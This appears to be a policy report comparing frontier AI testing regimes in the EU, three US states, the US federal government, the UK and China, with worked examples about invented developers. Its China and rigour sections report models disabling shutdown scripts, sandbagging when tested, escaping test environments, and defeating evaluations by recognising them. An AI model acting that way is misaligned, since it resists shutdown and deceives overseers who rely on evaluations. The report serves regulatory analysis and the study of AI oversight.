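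### Whether strict rules drive models away

Most of the largest developers have neither refused the EU's testing rules nor left Europe, which suggests that the rules are not driving developers out. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) discusses eight large American and European developers, and all but Meta signed at least the chapter of the Code of Practice that contains the testing commitments. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* also reports that most of the relevant providers have signed and are implementing the Code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all available in the EU.

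Refusing to sign is also different from leaving. Chinese labs that have not signed still publish weights that Europeans can download.

Strict testing rules therefore do not appear to have kept frontier models out of Europe so far. The number of signatures is less useful for judging whether the rules cause delays or missing features, because a signatory can still launch later in Europe than elsewhere. Developers also sign partly to protect themselves, since the Commission has warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, so developers have had only four months under full enforcement. Comparing EU and US release dates for every model above 10^25 FLOP, before and after that date, would be a better test.

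### Models kept inside the company or shared with a few partners

A developer can also withhold a model from everyone outside the company. The state laws address this most directly. They require large frontier developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can choose that schedule, while in New York the state must agree to it.

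The exemption for purely internal processes comes from Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, one of the notes that precede the Act's articles. Immediately after the exemption, the recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This could be read to cover even a systemic-risk model that no outsider uses. However, a recital only helps to interpret the articles and cannot create a duty by itself, and the articles impose these duties on companies that place a model on the market.

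Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, considers the question open but argues in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) that the Act covers most internal deployment. Apollo notes that a company usually gives its engineers a new model by building it into a system with an interface, tools and permissions. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Apollo argues that this includes a system that the company itself uses in the EU.

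Apollo accepts an exception for models developed and used solely for scientific research, but thinks it doesn't cover research aimed at a product. The EU AI Act would then apply to a model that A's European engineers used to design its successor. A weakness of Apollo's reading is that it leaves little room for the recital's exemption for internal processes, because nearly every useful internal model is part of some system. A also has a simpler defence if nobody in the EU uses the model or its output. Article 2(8) of the Act also excludes training and testing before release, so these do not trigger the duties.

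Sharing a model with a few partners is easier to classify. The EU sets no minimum number of customers, so supplying one commercial partner in Germany is enough to place a model on the EU market. The Commission's examples of this include copying a model onto a customer's own servers. The US state laws' exemption for outside testers probably would not cover a bank that used A's model to find flaws in its own software. A would then have to publish a transparency report, which would make it difficult to keep the preview secret. In China, a service for a few business partners is arguably not offered to the public, so the Interim Measures would not apply.

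The UK's testers and the US federal reviewers see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

### The choices open to A and B

Developer A, the American company with a 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP model, can reduce its EU duties by withholding the model. Its state duties began when it started training, assuming it works or sells in those states.

| A's choice | EU | Three states, once all duties apply | China |
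|---|---|---|---|
| Release worldwide, including mainland China | Representative and Article 55 duties | Full duties | Security assessment and filing for a public chatbot |
| Release everywhere except the EU | No duties if A clearly excludes the EU, including products built on the model | Full duties | Same as above |
| Share with a few partners | Full duties once a partner in the EU has commercial access | Full duties if partners use the model for their own work | Probably none |
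| Use only internally | Disputed | Safety framework and summaries of internal-use risks, but no transparency report | None |

Developer B, the Chinese lab with a 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP model, places the model on the EU market if it publishes the weights without restriction. It must appoint a representative before the upload, because the open-source exemption does not apply while the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk. If the Commission later accepts that the model does not pose such risk, and B's licence qualifies as free under the Act, B no longer needs the representative.

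B could instead exclude the EU in its licence. If Developer C, the European firm that fine-tunes B's model, used the model despite the exclusion, the burden would fall on C. C could owe the full Article 55 duties after fine-tuning with about a fiftieth of the compute B used for training. Whatever B decides, its model is too small for the state laws to apply. In China, B could publish the weights and offer its chatbot only to users abroad, apparently without filing.

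## Which risks have to be tested for

A developer subject to every regime has to test for two largely separate sets of harms. The EU and the three American states focus mainly on whether a model could cause or enable a disaster, such as a biological attack. China's filing procedure mainly covers what a chatbot tells the public, from calls for separatism to insults about someone's home region. The US federal review considers only cyber capability.

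### The EU's four named risks and the search for others

The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly. The risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The specific risks are in the Code of Practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A signatory must assess four risks for every model in the systemic-risk category:

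- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.** The model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes the attack much worse. The Code also includes accidents.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them.
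- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The signatory must also look for other systemic risks. It first lists possible risks, using what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including past incidents, and any relevant information from the AI Office. The Code suggests areas to consider, such as public mental health, discrimination, democratic processes and concentration of power. The signatory then analyses the characteristics and sources of each possible risk, and keeps those that meet the definition of systemic risk.

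Suppose that Developer A, the large American company, finds that millions of lonely users talk to its chatbot for hours a day. Emotional dependence would belong on its list of candidate risks. A would then have to judge whether the harm comes from the abilities of an advanced model or whether a much weaker chatbot would cause it too. If a weaker chatbot would, A could argue that the risk is not systemic, however serious it is. This step leaves developers a lot of discretion, so two honest companies could produce different lists.

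A developer that hasn't signed the Code has no fixed list of risks to test for, but it would struggle to justify leaving out any of the Code's four. Recital 110 of the Act includes weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and disinformation among its examples of systemic risk.

### Catastrophic risk in the three states

California's SB 53 puts numbers on the harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also have one of these causes:

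- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois follow the same template. None of the three laws prescribes a test for each cause, but a large frontier developer has to explain in its safety framework how it determines whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It's hard to see how a developer could do this without testing for each one. The framework's section on internal use must cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

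The definition resembles the EU's list but is narrower in ways that affect the choice of tests. The cyberattack clause covers a model that acts without meaningful oversight, so it does not seem to apply if a criminal gang directs the model step by step through an attack on a power grid. The EU's cyber-offence risk clearly covers such an attack. The single-incident rule excludes a model that helps with a million small frauds, even if the losses total $5 billion. The states' list also omits manipulation.

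California also excludes information publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A weapons test therefore needs a comparison group that can search the web. If novices do as well with a search engine as with the model, the developer has a good argument that its model adds no catastrophic risk.

### Cyber capability in Washington and a wider range in London

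A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409.

When the Commerce Department set out CAISI's role in June 2025, it gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks to examine. It also told CAISI to study foreign models for backdoors and covert influence. Which tests CAISI runs on an American developer's model depends on its agreement with that developer.

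UK AISI tests for the widest range of risks among the government testers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers chemistry and biology, cyber, and loss of control, which includes self-replication and deliberate underperformance in tests. It also covers the strength of safeguards and effects on society, such as political persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots. All of this testing is voluntary for developers.

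### China's 31 content risks

The standard that supports Chinese filing, GB/T 45654-2025, lists 31 risks in its Appendix A. A provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of them, in every language and type of content that the service offers, and updates it at least monthly. According to CSET's translation, the bank must include at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each risk in the other groups.

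| Group | Risks | What they include | Minimum questions for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of state power, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, other illegal content | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other | 450 |
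| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other | 140 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, and content too unreliable to help the user | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three quarters of them on politics and discrimination. The provider can choose how to distribute the other 870. The last group concerns services such as medical information, psychological counselling and critical infrastructure.

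None of the 31 risks is specifically about whether a model can help someone build a weapon or can escape human control. A recipe for nerve gas would probably count as illegal content or as a danger to someone's health, and working malware might count as illegal content too. But the test measures how often sampled answers contain a listed risk, so a model that could explain how to make nerve gas gives an acceptable answer if it refuses. The test doesn't measure what the model could do for a user who got past the refusal.

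TC260, the Chinese national cybersecurity standards committee that drafted the standard, knew about these other dangers. The talk *AI Policy in China* points out that the first draft, from May 2024, did not specify long-term risks, but that the committee's first AI Safety Governance Framework discussed frontier risks at length a few months later. The list in the final standard, published in April 2025, still covered only content. The most likely explanation is that the CAC wanted a tool for supervising public chatbots, and TC260 put frontier risks in a document with no legal force.

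### Misuse, agents and loss of control in Framework 3.0

TC260 released the third version of that framework on September 14, 2026, under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is not mandatory, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes it in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. Geopolitechs argues in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that the CAC keeps its influence over AI policy through these yearly updates. A developer can't fail a filing only for ignoring the framework, but the framework is a reasonable guide to what future standards may require.

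TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from its use, and wider effects on society. On misuse, it focuses mainly on hacking. It warns that attackers can now order complex attacks in ordinary language and could build autonomous cyber weapons. It adds that users can weaken or remove the safety mechanisms of open models, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy. This last risk applies directly to Developer B, the Chinese lab that publishes its weights.

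The 2025 version had already warned that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) interpret that version as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

Version 3.0 covers agents, meaning AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, much more extensively and includes an appendix on them. An agent may hold more permissions than it needs, misunderstand its goal, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or act on a corrupted memory. The framework also describes agents that start a cyberattack on their own initiative to help them finish a legitimate task. Under the American state laws, this would count as a catastrophic risk if the attack could do enough damage.

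In its passage on loss of control, TC260 says that models may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. It concludes that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety evaluations. Most of this would fit the EU Code's definition of loss of control with little change.

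It is less clear how much weight Chinese leaders give to the problem. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that policymakers there had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warn about. Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control over AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, the first time he is known to have done so. DigiChina's *Forum* on that speech casts doubt on whether he meant what AI safety researchers mean by the term. In September, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

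Officials' comments on testing suggest more ordinary priorities. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre listed contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails as gaps in compliance testing. A developer filing a service in December 2026 should expect questions about these issues well before any about pathogens.

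### State-backed benchmarks that include frontier risks

The strongest evidence that Chinese testing is widening is AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released in February 2026. It keeps the older tests of content and resistance to attack, and adds tests for model self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. It also adds tests for agents and for sectors such as energy and finance.

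A benchmark can list a risk long before anyone publishes results for it. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT's published results narrowed in 2025 to hallucinations and the security of coding models. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The test categories announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

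Another state-backed benchmark closely follows the filing standard. In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies to build it. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that it would cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in Appendix A. The centre helped to draft GB/T 45654, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The benchmark's six dimensions include content safety, fairness and privacy, but no separate test for weapons or loss of control.

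A 90-page TC260 report on AI agents identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, including one on security testing, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use.

### The risks side by side

The columns for the US federal government, UK AISI and China's governance framework describe no legal duties.

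| Risk | EU Code | Three states | US federal | UK AISI | China, filing standard | China, governance framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Named | Named | CAISI only (chemical and biological) | Chemical and biological | No capability test | In the 2025 version |
| Cyberattack directed by a person | Named | Apparently not covered | Federal review and CAISI | Yes | No capability test | Yes |
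| Cyberattack by a model acting alone | Named | Named | Federal review and CAISI | Yes | No capability test | Yes |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Not a stated priority | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | Named | No | No | Political persuasion | No test of persuasive ability | Emotional manipulation by robots |
| Forbidden political content | No | No | No | No | Yes | Illegal output in general |
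| Discrimination | If the developer identifies it as systemic | No | No | No | 9 risks | Yes |
| Privacy and personal information | If the developer identifies it as systemic | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### One biology result and one political result

Suppose A gives 200 novices a harmless laboratory task that stands in for one step in making a biological weapon. Half of them have only web search, and 10 of those 100 finish the task. The other half have web search and A's model with its safeguards off, and 45 finish.

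In the EU, this result concerns a named risk, and A would have to decide whether its safeguards reduce the danger enough for a release. In the US states, it is evidence of a possible catastrophic risk. A could not easily dismiss the model's help as public information, because the comparison group had access to the public web. A could still argue that help with one step falls short of expert-level assistance with a weapon. UK AISI and CAISI would want to see the result if A worked with them, but it would not make the model a covered frontier model under the executive order. China's filing standard does not require such an experiment, and the result would not hurt A's filing if the public chatbot refuses weapons questions.

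Now suppose A prepares the same chatbot for release in mainland China. The test bank includes 50 questions on separatism, and the model answers many of them with a balanced account of the arguments for Taiwanese independence. Chinese assessors would probably count those answers as violations. If enough answers in the whole sample fail, the service misses the required score and A may not get its filing accepted.

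No other regime would treat those answers as a safety problem. The state definition does not apply because the answers cause no deaths or property damage. The EU's manipulation risk concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs on a large scale, which does not describe a fair answer to a user's question. CAISI tested for the opposite fault when it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. It measured how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives and counted this against them.

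A can't make the Chinese version refuse every political question, because the standard also requires a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A would have to tune the model to discuss these subjects within limits the assessors accept, and that work would be of no use to it outside China.

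## What counts as adequate testing: required processes and pass marks

A regulator can judge testing by how the developer carried it out or by the model's score. For catastrophic risks, the EU and the three American states require developers to follow and document a procedure, but no law sets a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. China's filing standard sets pass marks for what a chatbot tells the public, mainly that at least 90 percent of sampled answers must be acceptable.

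### How the Code of Practice defines a good evaluation

The Code's Safety and Security chapter contains the most detailed process of any regime (reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). It matters even to developers that haven't signed the Code, because the Commission expects them to explain how their own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the Code's (Commission guidance, quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for laboratory staff by Kodama and Chen, 2026).

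A signatory starts by writing scenarios in which each risk leads to harm. For biological weapons, Developer A, the large American company, might describe a novice who uses its chatbot to grow a known pathogen in a rented laboratory. The company then gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as past incidents and what rival models can do, and uses it to design the tests.

The Code lists many acceptable kinds of test, including question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model improves people's performance. Developers choose among them but must include some open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour nobody predicted.

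Every evaluation in the full assessment must meet three standards of rigour:

- **Internal validity.** The result is accurate for the test setting. Large samples, repeated runs and close reading of the model's outputs all help to show this.
- **External validity.** The result is a fair guide to what would happen outside the test. The developer can document how the test differs from the real situation.
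- **Reproducibility.** Another team with the same data, code and conditions gets a consistent result.

The Code sets no minimum sample size, but very small trials are hard to defend under the first standard. In the invented trial from the previous section, 45 of 100 novices finished a harmless laboratory task with the help of A's model, against 10 of 100 who had only web search. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 24 to 46, so chance is an implausible explanation. If A had recruited only ten people for each group, and four had succeeded with the model and one without, the result would be much weaker evidence, because a gap at least that large in the model's favour would appear about 15 percent of the time even if the model gave no help.

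Testers must also draw out the model's full ability, which the Code calls elicitation. They can give the model more computing time per answer, better tools or better instructions, or fine-tune it for the task. At a minimum, they must match the skill and effort of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario, and the tools that ordinary users are likely to connect to it. They must also use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse in a test.

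Elicitation choices, such as the number of attempts allowed, can change a test result substantially. A model that completes a hacking task in 20 percent of attempts will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8^5). The 67 percent figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can retry freely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the practice of eight developers with this part of the Code. The methods it recorded included reporting success over five attempts in weapons tests and using flexible limits on output length in cyber tests.

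If a developer relies on safeguards to make a model acceptable, it must also test those safeguards, including against people who try to trick the model or remove its refusals by fine-tuning. The more the decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough this testing must be. Developer B, the Chinese lab that publishes its weights, would get little credit for training its model to refuse weapons questions, because anyone who downloads the model can undo that training.

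The Code also requires testers to have relevant expertise, enough computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Outside evaluators normally have to take part as well. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, one of the few numbers in this part of the text.

### Risk tiers and the decision to release

The developer then uses the test results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate". The developer compares its findings with risk tiers it defined in its safety framework. For each of the four named risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. The developer must also forecast when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

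Suppose A's framework puts a model in a high biological tier once half of novices can complete the laboratory task with its help, and 45 percent succeed with A's model. That result is below the threshold, but the Code requires a safety margin for weaknesses in the testing and for later improvements in the model. If A's testers think better tools could add ten points, A should treat any result above 40 percent as having reached the tier.

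Reaching a tier doesn't automatically prevent a release. A's framework must already describe the safeguards each tier requires. A adds and tests these safeguards, then assesses the risk again. It may proceed only if it determines that the remaining risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment after improving the safeguards.

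AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* defends this design on two grounds. Developers have to estimate actual risk, whereas they usually only compare test scores with capability thresholds. They also have to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, when they are under less pressure than just before a launch. The second argument is only partly convincing, because a developer can move its own tiers by updating its framework, though it must log and explain each change and give the AI Office the new version.

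The most demanding phrase in the Code is "state of the art", which applies to evaluation, elicitation and risk estimation. The Code's glossary sets it above best practice, which means the methods that providers of such models generally accept as the best available. Copying a competitor may therefore not be enough. A developer can use a less advanced method only if that method conclusively rules out the risk. The standard rises over time without any change to the text, so a test that was adequate in 2025 may not be adequate for a model released in 2027. The chairs who led the drafting asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and the AI Office to issue guidance in between.

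The Code's nearest equivalent to a pass mark is a comparison between models. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer is then exempt from some duties, such as using outside evaluators. This exemption is useful for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but not for a new flagship.

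### The state duty to follow one's own framework

The California act requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, and how it reviews both before deploying a model. The developer must also explain how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The act doesn't prescribe a test method or a level of rigour, and it doesn't make any particular standard compulsory.

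The wording of the framework therefore determines much of what the law requires. Suppose A's framework bars the release of any model that more than doubles novices' success unless its safeguards have withstood a month of red-teaming. Success rose 4.5-fold in the invented trial, so releasing the model without the red-teaming would break the law. If A had written only that it "considers uplift to novices among other factors", the same release would probably be lawful. A regulator could object that such a sentence doesn't describe a threshold, but the act has no rule on how precise a threshold must be.

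A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. The act sets no waiting period between loosening a threshold and releasing a model under the new one. Public criticism and the ban on materially false or misleading statements are deterrents, but neither prevents a developer from openly lowering its standards.

New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects. Kodama and Chen interpret this as requiring fuller frameworks than California does. The Illinois text uses California's wording, and its yearly audit will check whether the developer has complied with the act's framework section, so an auditor could approve a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework.

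Developers can meet the EU and state requirements with one document. METR (2025) has drafted a template framework that combines the Code with California's SB 53 and includes the Code's requirements for elicitation, rigour and safety margins. If a developer puts the Code's testing steps into its Californian framework, commitments that are voluntary in the EU become binding in California, which is a good reason to have the testing team check every sentence before publication.

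### The Chinese question banks and pass marks

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), requires at least 90 percent of a model's answers to be free of the 31 listed content risks. This threshold applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a provider can't meet it by putting a separate filter between the model and the user.

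Appendix B describes how to run the test. The provider builds three question banks and updates each at least once a month. The content bank has at least 2,000 questions, and the provider also needs written rules for deciding whether an answer contains one of the risks. Another bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, including at least 20 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks.

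The last bank has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on gender, age, health, and Chinese politics and history. A specialised service can leave out subjects unrelated to its field, but it must then include them among the questions to refuse. For example, a tax chatbot doesn't have to answer questions about history, but it should then refuse them consistently.

Testers draw random samples from the banks. The appendix also sets pass marks for training data, so a provider that doesn't read the standard until its model is finished may have already trained it on data that fails.

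| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the content bank, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers to the content bank, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
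| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The two refusal tests prevent a model from passing by refusing every question. Such a model would get a perfect score on the content bank, since a refusal contains none of the listed risks, but it would fail on the questions it should answer.

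Some parts of the standard require providers to follow a process. Providers have to take technical measures to improve accuracy and to inspect the model regularly for backdoors, but the standard sets no passing score for either. They also need a procedure for repeating the safety assessment after an important update.

### Why a reference appendix matters for filing

Appendix B is labelled "for reference", and the standard as a whole is only recommended. The 90 percent requirement is firmer than the rest of the test because it also appears in the main text, as something the provider "shall" ensure. The sample sizes and refusal percentages appear only in the appendix.

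These requirements matter because a provider needs a security assessment before it can file. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft as a supporting document that adds practical detail to the binding Interim Measures. The version TC260 issued in February 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, was written for providers carrying out their own safety assessments. The 2025 standard is also meant as a reference for regulators and outside testing bodies.

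The provider writing the assessment and the official reading it are therefore likely to use the same document. A provider could propose another method, but it would have to persuade the official that the method was as good, probably while competitors were submitting the expected figures. For planning purposes, the numbers are close to compulsory. It's less clear how rigidly officials apply them, so a score of exactly 90 percent on a provider's own questions may not guarantee acceptance.

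### What a sample of 1,000 answers can show

A sample gives only an estimate of how often a model answers acceptably. If the bank is large and testers choose 1,000 questions at random, the number of acceptable answers follows a binomial distribution. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is p passes with this probability:

P(pass) = Σ C(1000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(1000 − k), summed from k = 900 to k = 1000

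Each term is the probability of getting exactly k acceptable answers, and C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose those k questions from the 1,000. Near the pass mark, the standard deviation is about 9.5 answers, or just under one percentage point, so luck has a large effect on whether a model within a point of 90 percent passes.

| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing one sample | Chance of passing two independent samples |
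|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 91% | 88% | 77% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

The last column is closer to the actual test, which requires a pass from both human and software judges, but it assumes that the software is as accurate as the people. If the software catches every bad answer but wrongly rejects 2 percent of the good ones, a model with a true rate of 91 percent will score about 89 percent. A provider that wants to pass comfortably should aim for a true rate of at least 92 percent, and higher if its software tends to reject good answers.

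The result also depends less on chance when the question bank is smaller, because the sample covers more of it. At the minimum size of 2,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 covers half the bank. A model that answers 89 percent of that bank acceptably passes a single sample about 9 percent of the time, while a model at 91 percent passes about 95 percent of the time.

Repeated testing can undermine the pass mark, because the test method sets no limit on how many samples a provider may draw. With five fresh samples from a large bank, a model that averages 89 percent has about a 60 percent chance of passing at least once. To prevent this, an official could ask for a record of every test run or for a larger sample. With 10,000 questions, the same model would have less than a one in a thousand chance of passing any single test.

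A model can also pass on average while failing every question on one subject. Suppose a question bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on separatism. A model that gives unacceptable answers to those 50 and good answers to the rest scores 97.5 percent. It could also pass the refusal test. The bank of 500 questions that a model should refuse needs only 20 on separatism, so a model that answered those 20 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96 percent. An official who read the answers would presumably still reject the filing.

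### How each approach can miss a danger

Process duties have an obvious weakness, because the developer chooses its own thresholds. A's trial result of 45 percent would exceed a limit of 40 percent but not one of 60, and A chooses which limit applies. The EU provides some protection, because A has to justify its tiers to the AI Office, which can challenge them. In the American states, a developer can comply fully while using a threshold that few experts would consider safe. A careful process can also hide poor judgement, since a long and rigorous report may reach a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support.

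Pass marks encourage developers to train for the test. The Chinese standard suggests using a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This can fix faults, but the standard doesn't require the final test to use questions that weren't used in training. A model could learn acceptable answers to the whole bank and score 97 percent on it but only 85 percent on new questions about the same subjects. Monthly updates to the bank help, although the standard doesn't specify how many questions have to be new. The Code, by contrast, lists keeping test data out of training among the ways to show internal validity. One method is to place a unique string of characters in test files so that developers can find and exclude them.

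A model that recognises a test can defeat both approaches. In a capability test, it might hide an ability and stay below the developer's tier. In a content test, it might pass by answering more carefully than it would for an ordinary user. The Code defines this behaviour as a form of deception and requires testers to counter it, for example with techniques that reduce a model's ability to evade oversight. The Chinese test method has no equivalent check. Even the best available techniques, which the Code requires, may not work, and a developer that finds no sign of sandbagging may have missed it.

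### Why legislators avoided pass marks for catastrophic risk

The Code's drafters considered more measurable commitments but decided against them. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained stronger reporting commitments instead of key performance indicators, and advised readers not to expect any such indicators in the final version. The likely reason appears in the final Code's recitals, which describe finding the most effective safety methods as an "evolving challenge" and call for an interpretation that keeps up with AI development. A numerical limit adopted in 2025 would have been based on that year's tests and models.

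New York briefly had a stricter rule. The act the governor signed in December 2025 prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it also required developers to detail their testing procedures. The governor objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature repealed the text and adopted California's framework model rather than defining an unacceptable test result.

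The findings in the California and New York acts describe the main problem as a lack of information and don't discuss pass marks. According to the findings, leading developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported enough, or consistently enough, for the public and the government to rely on. Legislators who see the problem this way will require disclosure first. Requiring disclosure also suited the companies, which kept control of their own thresholds.

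A better argument against pass marks is that tests can't measure some harms directly. For Chinese regulators, a forbidden answer from a chatbot is itself the harm to prevent, so testers can collect a thousand answers and count the forbidden ones. Nobody can sample biological attacks, so a pass mark would have to rely on a stand-in task, and it is hard to say how much success at that task adds to the chance of a real attack.

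The acceptable rate of failure is also far lower. If a safeguard blocks every one of n independent attacks in a test, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in a million attempts, they would need around three million attempts without a failure, and the result would still apply only to the kinds of attack they had tried. A 90 percent pass mark is easy to test because it tolerates one failure in ten, which is far too many for a safeguard against nerve gas.

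These arguments justify leaving the final judgement open, but not leaving every part of the method to the developer. A regulator could set a minimum number of participants for a trial like A's, require several attempts at each task, and insist on unseen questions without deciding what score is too dangerous. The Code comes close to this by suggesting 20 business days. The state laws set no such minimums, so the quality of testing there depends mostly on what each developer has promised.

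## Who does the testing: developers, outside evaluators and governments

In all four jurisdictions, developers run most of the tests on their own models, because they have the model first and employ the people who know it best. The regimes differ mainly in who checks this work. The EU's Code of Practice normally requires outside evaluators to test the model too, Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, and Chinese officials question chatbots during the filing process. California and New York require no outside check. British and American government testers depend on developers' consent.

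### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their systemic-risk models but doesn't specify who must do it. Under the Code of Practice, signatories must have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The Code's glossary defines these evaluators as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and being free to reach their own conclusions (European Commission, 2025). A developer can apparently still pay for the work, but a small firm that earned most of its income from that developer would struggle to meet the definition.

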